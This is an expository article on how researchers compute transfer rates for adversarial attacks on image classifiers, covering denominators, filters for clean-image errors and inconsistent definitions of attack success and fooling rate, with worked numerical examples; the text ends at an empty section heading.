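# Measuring Adversarial Transfer Rates: Filters, Denominators and Image Selection

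## What a transfer rate measures and why one experiment yields many

A transfer rate measures how often an attack computed on one image classifier also works on another. The attack makes a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and the altered picture is called an adversarial image. Researchers noticed in 2013 that these images often mislead classifiers that weren't used to make them. Papers have since reported this effect as a single percentage, but they differ on which images it should count.

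An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. Most transfer studies use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and even good classifiers get some of them wrong without any attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used five well-known networks whose accuracy on clean images, those with no added perturbation, was between 68.3% and 74.6%. The networks therefore misclassified roughly three in ten photographs before any attack, and much of the disagreement about counting concerns what to do with those photographs.

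Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would move a network's prediction to a chosen wrong label, and for every picture they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. Later attacks usually fix the permitted size in advance. A digital photograph stores the brightness of each colour at each point as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 16/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 16, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116. The limit, usually written ε, is a fraction because many programs rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, adopts 16/255 as common practice.

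The simplest attack that respects such a limit is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let J be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the true label y. The attacker computes, for each pixel value in the image x, whether raising or lowering it would increase J, and then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

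$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so negligible changes to each one add up to a large shift in the output. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps of the same kind and clip the result back inside the limit after each one.

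### Source, target and the attacker's position

Computing the gradient requires the classifier's internal parameters. These come from the source model, called the surrogate in many papers, and an adversarial image that fools this model is a white-box success. The attacker then submits the same image to a target model, or victim, whose internals the attacker cannot see.

Transfer matters for security because an attacker can craft adversarial images on a different model, so a company that keeps its own model secret can still be exposed. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested this on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a simple substitute on the returned labels, computed adversarial images on the substitute and submitted them. The Amazon classifier mislabelled 96.19% of them and the Google classifier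 88.94%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the same strategy on a service run by the company MetaMind, which mislabelled 84.24% of the images at a perturbation limit of 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is nearly five times 16/255, and in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) objected that images with such visible changes hardly count as adversarial. The approach still works on models larger than those of 2016. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) use openly available image encoders to make pictures that commercial multimodal models describe as something else.

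The transfer rate also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular label chosen beforehand. Targeted attacks are far harder to transfer. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted images on the network VGG-16, the four other networks mislabelled between 78% and 95% of them. When they made targeted images on VGG-16 by the same optimisation approach, the others output the chosen label for 1% or 2%. They also submitted 100 targeted images, made on four networks at once, to the commercial service Clarifai.com. By their subjective judgement, 76% of these 100 images drew labels irrelevant to the true content, and 18% of the same 100 drew labels close to the intended one.

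Why transfer happens is still somewhat disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that is harmful for one is harmful for the rest. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, which counts against that explanation for large models. But they also found that the boundaries between correct and incorrect predictions lie in similar places across networks. No counting rule depends on which explanation is right, but the perturbation size ε matters to all of them, and a transfer rate quoted without it is close to meaningless.

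### Four facts about each image

Suppose a researcher has a set of labelled images, a source, a target and an untargeted attack. Both models classify every image twice, once clean and once perturbed. Each image then yields four yes/no facts:

- whether the source labelled the clean image correctly
- whether the target labelled the clean image correctly
- whether the source is wrong after the attack
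- whether the target is wrong after the attack

Sixteen combinations are possible, and a complete record of the experiment is the number of images in each. A transfer rate reduces these counts to one fraction, |N| / |D|, where D is a set of images and N is the subset of D that counts as successful transfer. The experiment doesn't determine D or N, so the researcher has to choose them. Nearly every untargeted rate in the literature has this form. The exceptions depend on the labels themselves, for instance on whether a wrong prediction changed to a different wrong prediction.

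A hypothetical experiment with 1,000 images shows how the same results can yield many transfer rates. The source model classifies 800 of the clean images correctly, and the target model classifies 700 correctly.

| Result on the clean image | Images | Target wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 620 | 285 |
| Only the source correct | 180 | 171 |
| Only the target correct | 80 | 48 |
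| Neither correct | 120 | 116 |
| All images | 1,000 | 620 |

In the top row, both models classify all 620 images correctly before the attack. The attack fools the source on 558 of these images, and the target misclassifies 279 of those 558. The other 6 of the target's 285 errors in this row are on images where the attack did not fool the source. The target also makes 620 errors in total after the attack, but the match is a coincidence.

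This one table yields defensible-looking transfer rates from 27.9% to 62.0%, with the same models, images and perturbations throughout. Part of the spread comes from the target's mistakes on clean images. The target misclassified 300 clean images and still misclassifies 287 of them after the attack, and a researcher can count those 287 as successes or leave them out. The researcher can also keep or drop the images that the source misclassified when clean, and can require that the attack fooled the source before checking the target. When a condition rules an image out of the numerator, the researcher can also remove it from the denominator or keep it there, which lowers the rate.

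Authors usually call a transfer figure the "attack success rate" (ASR), whichever of these choices they made, so the term does not identify which fraction they computed.

### How the early studies counted

This variety dates back to the earliest work on the subject. Szegedy and colleagues trained several small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbed the training images until a given network got all of them wrong, and tested the other networks on the perturbed images. Their table gives each network's error on the whole distorted set, which includes mistakes the network would have made without the attack. One deliberately crude linear classifier had an error of 21.2% on the undistorted training images. Its error was 22.7% on adversarial images made with another linear classifier and 21.1% on images made with a network with two hidden layers. Read as transfer rates, the last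 two figures suggest that about one attack in five transfers, but comparing them with the error on undistorted images suggests that almost none does.

The choice of denominator also affected Goodfellow and colleagues' measurements of how often two models give an adversarial image the same wrong label. On images that their main network misclassified, a simpler softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time. When they counted only images that both models misclassified, agreement rose to 84.6%. For another simple model, a radial basis function network, the same restriction raised agreement from 16.0% to 54.3%. They noted that the lower figures mostly reflected how often each model erred.

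Papernot and colleagues use two different rules to count transfers. Their formal definition counts the images on which the target's prediction changes when the perturbation is added, regardless of the true label. Their reported percentages are the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies. If an image shows a 1 but the target labels it "7" both before and after the attack, the definition excludes it and the reported percentage counts it as a success. The difference seldom matters on MNIST, where a good network misclassifies few clean images, but it does matter for classifiers that get a quarter or more of their clean images wrong.

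Such classifiers entered transfer studies in late 2016, when three groups tested transfer on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues argued that studying transfer between models is of little use if they cannot label the original image correctly. They therefore attacked only 100 images, drawn at random from those in the 2012 ImageNet competition's 50,000-image validation set that all five of their networks classified correctly. The condition applied to the whole model panel, the set of models compared in the study, so a comparison between two networks could exclude an image because a third had misclassified it. VGG-16 alone misclassifies 31.7% of the validation images, so the rule excluded at least that share.

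For untargeted attacks they then reported accuracy, the percentage of the 100 adversarial images that the target still classified correctly, so a lower value means more transfer. For targeted attacks they reported a "matching rate", the percentage that the target classified as the attacker's chosen label. They counted images even if the attack had failed on the source. ResNet-50, for example, still correctly labelled 5 of the 100 images made on it with a one-step gradient attack, and those 5 stayed in the count for every other network. In the invented experiment, with its two models as the whole panel, this rule would use only the top row of the table.

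Rozsa and colleagues also kept only images that every model in their panel classified correctly. They took 10,000 of them, ten from each category, and used training images where Liu's group had used validation images. Their attacks increased the perturbation just until the source failed, so every image tested on the other seven networks had already fooled the source. The resulting rates differ greatly from Liu's. FGSM images made on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50 in 12.13% of cases, while in Liu and colleagues a closely related one-step attack between the same two architectures left ResNet-50 wrong on 89%. Counting rules explain little of this gap. Liu's perturbations averaged about 23 steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, while Rozsa's were only as large as needed to fool the source.

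Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took 1,000 random test images, with no condition on clean predictions, and computed an adversarial version of each on the source. They kept the images that the source classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack. Their transfer rate is the share of these images whose adversarial versions the target also misclassifies. The rate doesn't depend on the target's clean predictions, so an image that the target had wrong from the start can still count as transfer. In the invented experiment, this rule draws on the two rows in which the source was correct.

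This paper is unusually informative because an appendix reports the target's error on all 1,000 adversarial images, without the filter. The filtered rate describes an attacker who checks each image against the source and deploys only those that fool it, while the unfiltered rate describes one who perturbs every available image and hopes for as many errors as possible. The table below shows both rates for two copies of the network Inception v3 that differ in their random starting point, with ε at 16 steps. "Basic iterative" is repeated FGSM with small steps. The "least-likely" attack also moves the image in small steps, toward the label to which the source assigns the lowest probability.

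| Attack | Source error, all images | Target error, filtered images | Target error, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely | 100% | 13% | 32% |

Filtering raises the FGSM transfer rate by four points and cuts the least-likely attack's rate by more than half. The filter removes two kinds of image, with opposite effects on the rate. Attacked images that don't fool the source tend not to fool the target either, so removing them raises the rate. Images that the source misclassified even before the attack tend to be hard for the target too, so removing them lowers it. FGSM fails on the source fairly often, so the first effect is larger. The least-likely attack fools the source almost every time, so only the second effect remains.

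A rough calculation shows how strong that is. Inception v3 labels about 78% of clean test images correctly, so about 780 of the 1,000 images pass the filter for the least-likely attack. The target gets 13% of those wrong, which is about 100 errors. The unfiltered count is about 320 errors, so the other 220 or so must be on images that the source misclassified before they were perturbed.

The choice also changes the margin between attacks. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and that order holds under either count. But FGSM leads the basic iterative attack by ten points in the filtered column and by only one point in the unfiltered column, or about ten images out of 1,000.

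### The same label today

A decade later, authors still use the same name for different fractions. Wang and colleagues complain that the field lacks a standard evaluation framework. They define attack success rate as the share of all adversarial images that the target misclassifies, with no condition on clean predictions or on the source. In their benchmark, FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time, so under this definition the attack appears to work better on a model it never used. Part of the 54.6% may be images that VGG-16 would have mislabelled anyway, but readers cannot work out how large that part is from the rate alone.

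*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) also divides by every image in the dataset. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) uses the same abbreviation, ASR, but divides only by the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, and it presents this condition as standard in robustness evaluation. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in two ways. In its glossary, the rate is the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. A page later it is Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial images that fooled the source and Q is the number of those that also fooled the target.

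Some authors do argue for their choice. The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines transfer as a conditional probability and objects to earlier work that used a joint one, because a joint probability also depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the source. That is a sound reason if the aim is to isolate transfer from those factors. But a conditional rate is less useful for judging how much damage an attack does, because an attack that rarely fools even its own source can still have a high rate on the few images where it succeeds.

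## What counts as a success: error rate, accuracy drop and fooling rate

A researcher who keeps every image in the denominator must still decide what counts as a successful attack. The target model might have to give a wrong label, change its label, or give a particular label chosen by the attacker. Papers have used all three rules, and in the hypothetical 1,000-image experiment the first two give success rates that differ by almost 14 points.

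### Three measures on the same images

Let n be the number of images, x_i a clean image, x'_i its adversarial version and y_i its true label. Let f(x) be the label that the target predicts for an image x. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The all-image error rate E is the share of adversarial images that the target labels incorrectly:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f(x'_i) \neq y_i]$$

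The accuracy drop D is the target's accuracy on the clean images minus its accuracy on the adversarial ones, in percentage points:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f(x_i) = y_i] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f(x'_i) = y_i]$$

The label-change rate L compares the target's two predictions with each other and makes no use of the true label:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

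The hypothetical experiment fixes E and D, but L depends on which wrong labels the target gave. Suppose that, under attack, the target changes its label for 150 of the 300 images whose clean versions it misclassified. It gives 13 of these the right label and 137 another wrong one.

| Target's label, before → after | Images | Error rate | Accuracy drop | Label-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → wrong | 333 | counts | counts | counts |
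| Right → right | 367 | – | – | – |
| Wrong → right | 13 | – | subtracts | counts |
| Wrong → another wrong label | 137 | counts | – | counts |
| Wrong → same wrong label | 150 | counts | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 (62.0%) | 320 (32.0 points) | 483 (48.3%) |

All three measures count the 333 images in the top row. They differ only in how they count the 300 images that the target misclassified from the start.

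If an attack leaves every image unchanged, the accuracy drop and the label-change rate are both zero, but the error rate is still 30%, the model's error rate on clean images.

The measures also require different data. The error rate requires true labels and one run of the target on the adversarial images, so it takes the least computation on a labelled benchmark. The accuracy drop also requires a second run, on the clean images. The label-change rate requires both runs but no true labels, so a researcher can compute it on unlabelled photographs.

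### How clean errors enter the error rate

Every image that the target gets wrong after the attack was either right or wrong before it. Write a for the target's clean accuracy, r for the target-correct rate (the share of initially correct images that the attack overturns) and s for the share of clean errors that stay wrong. The first group has an·r such images and the second has (1 − a)n·s. Dividing by n gives

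$$E = a\,r + (1-a)\,s$$

In the example, r is 333/700, or 47.6%, and s is 287/300, or 95.7%. The two terms are 33.3% and 28.7%, which add up to an error rate of 62.0%. Nearly half of the error rate therefore comes from images that the model already misclassified before the attack.

The same bookkeeping gives D = ar − (1 − a)(1 − s), and adding the clean error to this returns the error rate:

$$E = (1-a) + D$$

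For one target and one set of images, the clean error 1 − a is constant, so error rate and accuracy drop rank attacks in the same order. They can rank targets differently, however. For example, if an attack overturns 20% of each target's correct predictions and corrects none of its mistakes, a target with 80% clean accuracy has an error rate of 36% and a drop of 16 points, while a target with 50% clean accuracy has an error rate of 60% and a drop of 10 points. The less accurate target looks much more vulnerable by error rate and less vulnerable by accuracy drop, although the attack overturned the same share of correct predictions on both.

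Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) reported both measures in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training mixes adversarial images into a network's training data, and they proposed taking some of those images from other, fixed networks. They define attack success as the error rate over all images. Under the worst of their transferred attacks, their best ImageNet network misclassified 27.0% of 10,000 images. Its clean error was 20.2%, so the attack raised its error by about 6.8 points.

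They put the loss at 7.4 points because they subtracted the clean error of the undefended network, 19.6%. Their figure therefore includes any accuracy lost by adding the defence, as well as the effect of the attack. Subtracting the defended network's own clean error is also legitimate, and it isolates the effect of the attack.

### Perturbations that correct mistakes

The accuracy drop is a net figure, since corrected mistakes cancel new ones. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked classifiers of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which are electrical signals measured at the scalp. They define the attack success rate as the share of initially correct predictions that the perturbation overturns, and warn that it doesn't equal the accuracy drop, because a perturbation can also correct errors.

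Cong and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies which of four movements a person is imagining. It was right on 54.37% of the recordings both before and after they added random noise, even though the noise overturned 12.62% of its correct predictions. About 7 in every 100 recordings went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right, so the two effects cancelled out.

Accuracy can even rise under a deliberate attack. On a task of detecting epileptic seizures, an attack that ignores the classification task and simply distorts the encoder's output raised one classifier's accuracy from 66.06% to 69.21%, while overturning 10.58% of its correct predictions. Those losses come to about 7 points of accuracy, so the corrections must have been worth about 10. (These are averages over patients, so the sums are approximate.)

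Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell in the same test from 54.00% to 51.81%. About 91% of the recordings contain no seizure, and a perturbation that shifts predictions toward "no seizure" would produce this pattern. The accuracy drop therefore depends on the mix of classes in the test set as well as on the attack.

The cancellation also appears in averages over 36 combinations of dataset, model and test protocol. This attack overturned 22.32% of correct predictions on average but lowered accuracy by only 6.79 points. With an average clean accuracy of 65.63%, the expected drop would be roughly 14 or 15 points if no wrong predictions had become correct.

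The number of classes strongly affects how often a perturbation corrects a mistake. When there are only two, any mistake that changes label becomes correct. On ImageNet a mistake can move to any of 998 other wrong labels, so a perturbation not designed to correct it rarely produces the right one. In the hypothetical experiment only 13 of 300 mistakes are corrected, so the accuracy drop of 32.0 points is close to the 33.3 points of correct predictions lost. For ImageNet the accuracy drop is therefore a fair approximation to the share of correct predictions lost, provided the paper reports the clean accuracy.

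### Four meanings of "fooling rate"

"Fooling rate" originally meant the label-change rate. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's labels for most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change the network's label for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that would, adds it to the current one and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. It stops once the share of images with a changed label passes a chosen threshold. The search doesn't use true labels, so label change was a natural measure.

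The same paper also uses the fooling rate to measure transfer. A perturbation computed on VGG-19, which changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the predictions of five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. The paper describes these images as misclassified, but some may not be, because an image whose label changes from wrong to right also counts as fooled.

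Readers can't convert these figures into error rates. A perturbation made on GoogLeNet changed the label on 39.2% of the images for VGG-16, whose clean error is 31.7%. If the perturbation corrected none of those errors, VGG-16's error rate under attack would be 70.9% if every label change fell on an image it had right, 39.2% if as many as possible fell on images it already had wrong, and 58.5% if changes occurred at the same rate in both groups.

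Later authors used "fooling rate" for other quantities, as Gu and colleagues did with their two definitions. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, use it for a fourth quantity. They simulated metal reflectors placed around military vehicles to make a classifier mislabel the vehicles' radar images. They cite Moosavi-Dezfooli's paper for the term, but their formula gives the target-correct rate. They also equate fooling rate with "attack success rate" and with the error rate of Goodfellow's 2014 paper.

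| Where "fooling rate" appears | What counts as fooled | Out of | In the 1,000-image example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | label changed | all images | 48.3% |
| Gu and colleagues, glossary | target wrong after the attack | all images | 62.0% |
| Gu and colleagues, formula | target wrong after the attack | images that fooled the source | needs the source's result on every image |
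| Lemeire and colleagues | target right before, wrong after | images the target had right | 47.6% |

The first and last percentages are close only by chance. If 250 of the target's 300 clean errors had changed label instead of 150, the label-change rate would be 58.3% and the target-correct rate would still be 47.6%.

The mix-up does no harm in the radar study because its five classifiers label between 98.8% and 99.7% of clean test images correctly, so there are very few clean errors on which the measures could differ. The main network has 99.6% accuracy and a reported fooling rate of 69.1%. By the identity, its all-image error rate must lie between about 68.8% and 69.2%.

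### The adversarially trained target in TransferAttack

In their benchmark, TransferAttack, Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the all-image error rate. Their glossary describes a benign sample as a clean input that networks can classify correctly, which would exclude images misclassified before the attack, but their formula doesn't impose that condition. Most of the untargeted attacks are generated on a ResNet-50, and the targets include seven other ordinary networks and five defences.

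I-FGSM, the iterative version of FGSM, has an attack success rate of 39.7% on one of the defences, a network with adversarial training. On the seven undefended networks other than the source, its rate is between 7.5% and 36.5%. Taken at face value, these results mean that a network trained to resist adversarial images is easier to fool than any of the seven undefended ones.

The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA), which is much stronger than I-FGSM, averages gradients from several points around the current image instead of relying on one. It raises the rate from I-FGSM's 36.5% to 84.6% on VGG-16 and from 17.7% to 81.9% on Inception v3, but by only ten points, to 49.7%, on the adversarially trained network. The lowest rate of any untargeted attack on this network is 38.4%, so there seems to be a floor just below 40%.

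Clean errors would explain such a floor, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists five ResNet-50 networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel, with clean accuracies from 54.53% to 73.73%. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports 59.05% for another such network, a clean error of about 41%.

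These figures come from ordinary ImageNet evaluations, whereas the benchmark's 1,000 images come from a 2017 competition and may be easier to classify. Defences can still misclassify many competition images, even without an attack. In *CAAD 2018* (2018), one defence misclassified 22.2% of a 1,000-image development set that had not been attacked.

TransferAttack's tables have no row for clean images, so the explanation is an inference. The identity shows how much depends on the missing clean error rate. The table below gives the share of correct predictions each attack would have overturned, assuming that every image misclassified when clean stays misclassified under attack.

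| Assumed clean error | Overturned by I-FGSM | Overturned by GRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 37.1% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 28.1% |
| 38% | 2.7% | 18.9% |

If the target's clean error were 38%, GRA would be about seven times as effective as I-FGSM on it, although the ratio of their published rates is only 1.25. The clean error can't be much higher than 38%, because the error rate under one attack was 38.4%, and an attack that leaves all the model's existing mistakes in place can't lower the error rate below the clean error.

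The perturbations could also cause part of the floor. The 59.05% network kept only about 27% accuracy under a white-box attack limited to 5/255, and the benchmark allows 16/255, where even a poorly aimed perturbation may cause some errors. Running the 1,000 clean images through the network once would show how much of the 39.7% comes from images it already misclassifies.

The floor adds the same amount to every attack's score on this target, so it can't change their order. But it shrinks the apparent ratios between the scores and makes comparing this network with the undefended ones almost meaningless. It also raises the averages in the benchmark's summary column, which cover all 13 models, including the source. The adversarially trained network contributes about 3 points to I-FGSM's average of 27.7%.

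### Requiring a chosen label

A targeted attack has to meet a stricter condition. If t_i is the label that the attacker chose for image i, the targeted success rate is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f(x'_i) = t_i]$$

Clean errors contribute almost nothing here, because a network that mislabels a photograph will seldom output the attacker's target label t_i by chance. If t_i is drawn at random from the 999 wrong labels, this would happen in about one in a thousand mistakes. If the attacker instead picks a class close to the true one, ordinary confusion between the two produces some successes. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by choosing each target label by hand, so that its meaning was far from what the picture showed.

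Under this rule, scores on TransferAttack's adversarially trained network no longer have a floor. Nearly all targeted attacks score between 0.0% and 0.3% on it, including some that work well on other networks. For example, L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step, gets VGG-16 to output the chosen label on 80.5% of images, but the adversarially trained network on only 0.2%.

The exception is OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes the gradient. It scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, more than twice its 19.7% on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks achieve little against defences, but they don't discuss this result. Clean errors can't account for the 45.2%, so the network is vulnerable to at least one targeted attack.

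The near-zero scores fit the idea that most of the untargeted floor consists of old mistakes, but they don't prove it, because a perturbation can cause an error without producing the chosen label. When one team in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) added random image transformations to its targeted attack, the images typically made classifiers output a wrong label other than the intended one. The team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well, though the same images would have scored well on the all-image error rate. T measures control over the target's output, so it can be low even when the target is wrong most of the time.

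### Top-1 and top-5 error

All the untargeted measures so far are top-1 measures, meaning they use only the target's highest-scoring label. The indicator 1[f(x'_i) ≠ y_i] also ignores how similar the two labels are. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, and separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". An attack that changes a photograph's label from "sunglasses" to "sunglass" counts as a full success, just as it would if it changed the label to "ambulance".

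Near-identical classes inflate both parts of the identity. They produce many clean errors because little in the images distinguishes one class from the other. They also produce easy successes because the target's scores for the two classes are often nearly equal, so a small perturbation reverses their order.

The older remedy was top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only when the true label is missing from the target's five highest-scoring labels. Liu and colleagues reported top-1 results in their main text and top-5 results in an appendix. Tramèr and colleagues reported the two side by side. The table gives clean error on the full test set and, on 10,000 images, the worst error under attacks transferred from other networks.

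| Network | Top-1, clean | Top-1, attacked | Top-5, clean | Top-5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | 23.6% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 44.4% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 20.2% | 27.0% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

On the undefended Inception v3, the attack adds 29.2 points of top-1 error and 18.4 points of top-5 error, so most of the added mistakes push the true label out of the top five. On the version with ensemble adversarial training, the attack adds 10.4 points of top-1 error but only 3.6 points of top-5 error, so about two thirds of the added mistakes leave the true label in the top five. Top-1 error alone therefore understates what the defence achieved. The comparison is slightly rough because the worst attack may differ between the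 two criteria.

The criterion can also change which attack ranks first when results are close. Tramèr and colleagues transferred one-step attacks from four other networks to an adversarially trained Inception v3. Inception v4 was the best source by top-1 error, at 36.3% against 35.9% for an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. The Inception ResNet v2 led by top-5 error, at 14.5% against 13.6%. These gaps are only 40 and 90 images out of 10,000, so they are weak evidence of which source is better.

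Top-5 error uses an arbitrary cut-off and only partly deals with near-identical classes. A photograph of a husky can have five other breeds ranked above the true label and count as an error, even though the network recognised a dog. An attack can also make "ambulance" the top label for a photograph of sunglasses and leave "sunglasses" second. Top-5 error doesn't count this, although a system that acts on the first label would be badly wrong. Gu and colleagues list a finer measure, the rank of the true class after the attack, which distinguishes a true label that slipped to second place from one that fell to five-hundredth.

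## Leaving out images a model already gets wrong

Clean errors inflate the all-image error rate. To avoid this, a researcher can run the clean images through a model first and count only the ones it labels correctly. A transfer experiment involves at least two models, so the researcher must also decide which models' mistakes to leave out. Papers use four different filters, which can lower the transfer rate from 62.0% to 46.0% in the hypothetical 1,000-image experiment.

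### The four filters

Let F be the set of images that pass the filter and W the set that the target gets wrong after the attack. Each filtered rate is

$$\frac{|W \cap F|}{|F|}$$

so an image that fails the filter disappears from both the numerator and the denominator. The filters differ in which model must label the clean image correctly: the source, the target, both of them, or every model in the panel. The first three give the source-correct, target-correct and both-correct rates.

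| Filter on clean images | Images kept | Target wrong after the attack | Rate | Rate if the attack did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 620 | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| Source correct | 800 | 456 | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Target correct | 700 | 333 | 47.6% | 0% |
| Both correct | 620 | 285 | 46.0% | 0% |

With only two models, the panel-wide filter is the same as the both-correct filter. Suppose the study also includes a third model, which misclassifies 120 of the 620 clean images that the other two get right. The panel-wide filter removes those 120, leaving 500. The target misclassifies the adversarial versions of between 165 and 285 of the remaining images, depending on which ones were removed. The transfer rate for the same source, target and attack could therefore range from 33.0% to 57.0%, even though the third model played no part in the attack.

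The source-correct filter removes only some of the target's existing mistakes. The target misclassified 60% of the clean images that the source got wrong, which the filter removes, and 22.5% of those that the source got right, which it keeps. Of the 456 errors counted under this filter, 285 are on images that the target originally got right and 171 are on images that it already got wrong. Those 171 errors contribute 21.4 of the 57.0 points. An attack that did nothing would still score 22.5%, and would score zero only if the filter required the target to classify the clean image correctly.

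### How the filter can reverse a ranking

The choice also affects which of two targets looks more vulnerable. Suppose a researcher tests the same 1,000 adversarial images on two targets, and each target misclassifies the adversarial version of every image whose clean version it already misclassified.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 60 | 200 |
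| Target-correct rate | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong after the attack, all images | 460 | 400 |
| All-image error rate | 46% | 40% |

Target 1 has the higher all-image error rate, but 400 of its 460 errors are unrelated to the attack. Target 2 is two and a half times as vulnerable as Target 1 by the target-correct rate.

The earlier identity shows when this happens. If images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, a target with clean accuracy a and target-correct rate r still labels a(1 − r) of all images correctly after the attack, so its all-image error rate is 1 − a(1 − r). Target 2 still labels 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the images correctly. Target 1 still labels 90% of the images it had right correctly, so the all-image error rate ranks it as more vulnerable than Target 2 whenever its clean accuracy is below 66.7%.

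### The case for filtering

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compares targets that differ greatly in quality. It covers 60 detectors, which combine six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. The attacker perturbs 2,000 fake images so that a detector will accept them as authentic. Let m_t(x) be target t's score for image x, measured from its decision threshold, so that a score of zero or more means "fake". The images that count are the fakes that the target caught before the attack:

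$$C_t = \{i : m_t(x_i) \geq 0\}$$

The success rate from source s to target t is the share of these that the target accepts after the attack:

$$ASR_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{|C_t|} \sum_{i \in C_t} 1[m_t(x_i^{adv,s}) < 0]$$

This is the target-correct rate. The paper uses the filter to separate failures caused by the attack from errors the detector already made, and so make detectors of different quality easier to compare.

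That reason matters here because some of the detectors are weak and the measured transfer rates are low. On a test set that mixes all the types of manipulation, the detectors' AUC ranges from 51% to 96%. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real image, so guessing gives 50%.) One of the two attacks succeeds on 7.21% of the images, averaged over all pairs of different detectors. If a typical detector missed 20% of the fakes before any attack, counting those images would raise the rate from about 7% to about 26%, and most of that 26% would be the detectors' ordinary mistakes.

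Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule in *SOUNDBREAK* to models that answer questions about videos. They perturb only the soundtrack and measure the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

The deepfake study calls this filter standard and cites *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) as support. But that paper defines the success rate as the number of attacked samples the model misclassifies divided by the total number of attacked samples. Unless Serrano and colleagues had already removed the samples the model gets wrong without an attack, this is the error rate over all images.

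The difference could affect one of Serrano and colleagues' conclusions. They trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, where clean AUC fell from 95.4% to 79.8%. Three attacks still succeeded on 45.5% to 66.7% of the images from the second dataset, and they infer that attackers don't need access to the defender's data. They may well be right, but the detectors also worked less well on the second dataset, which would produce more "successes" there even without an attack.

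### A common set of correctly labelled images

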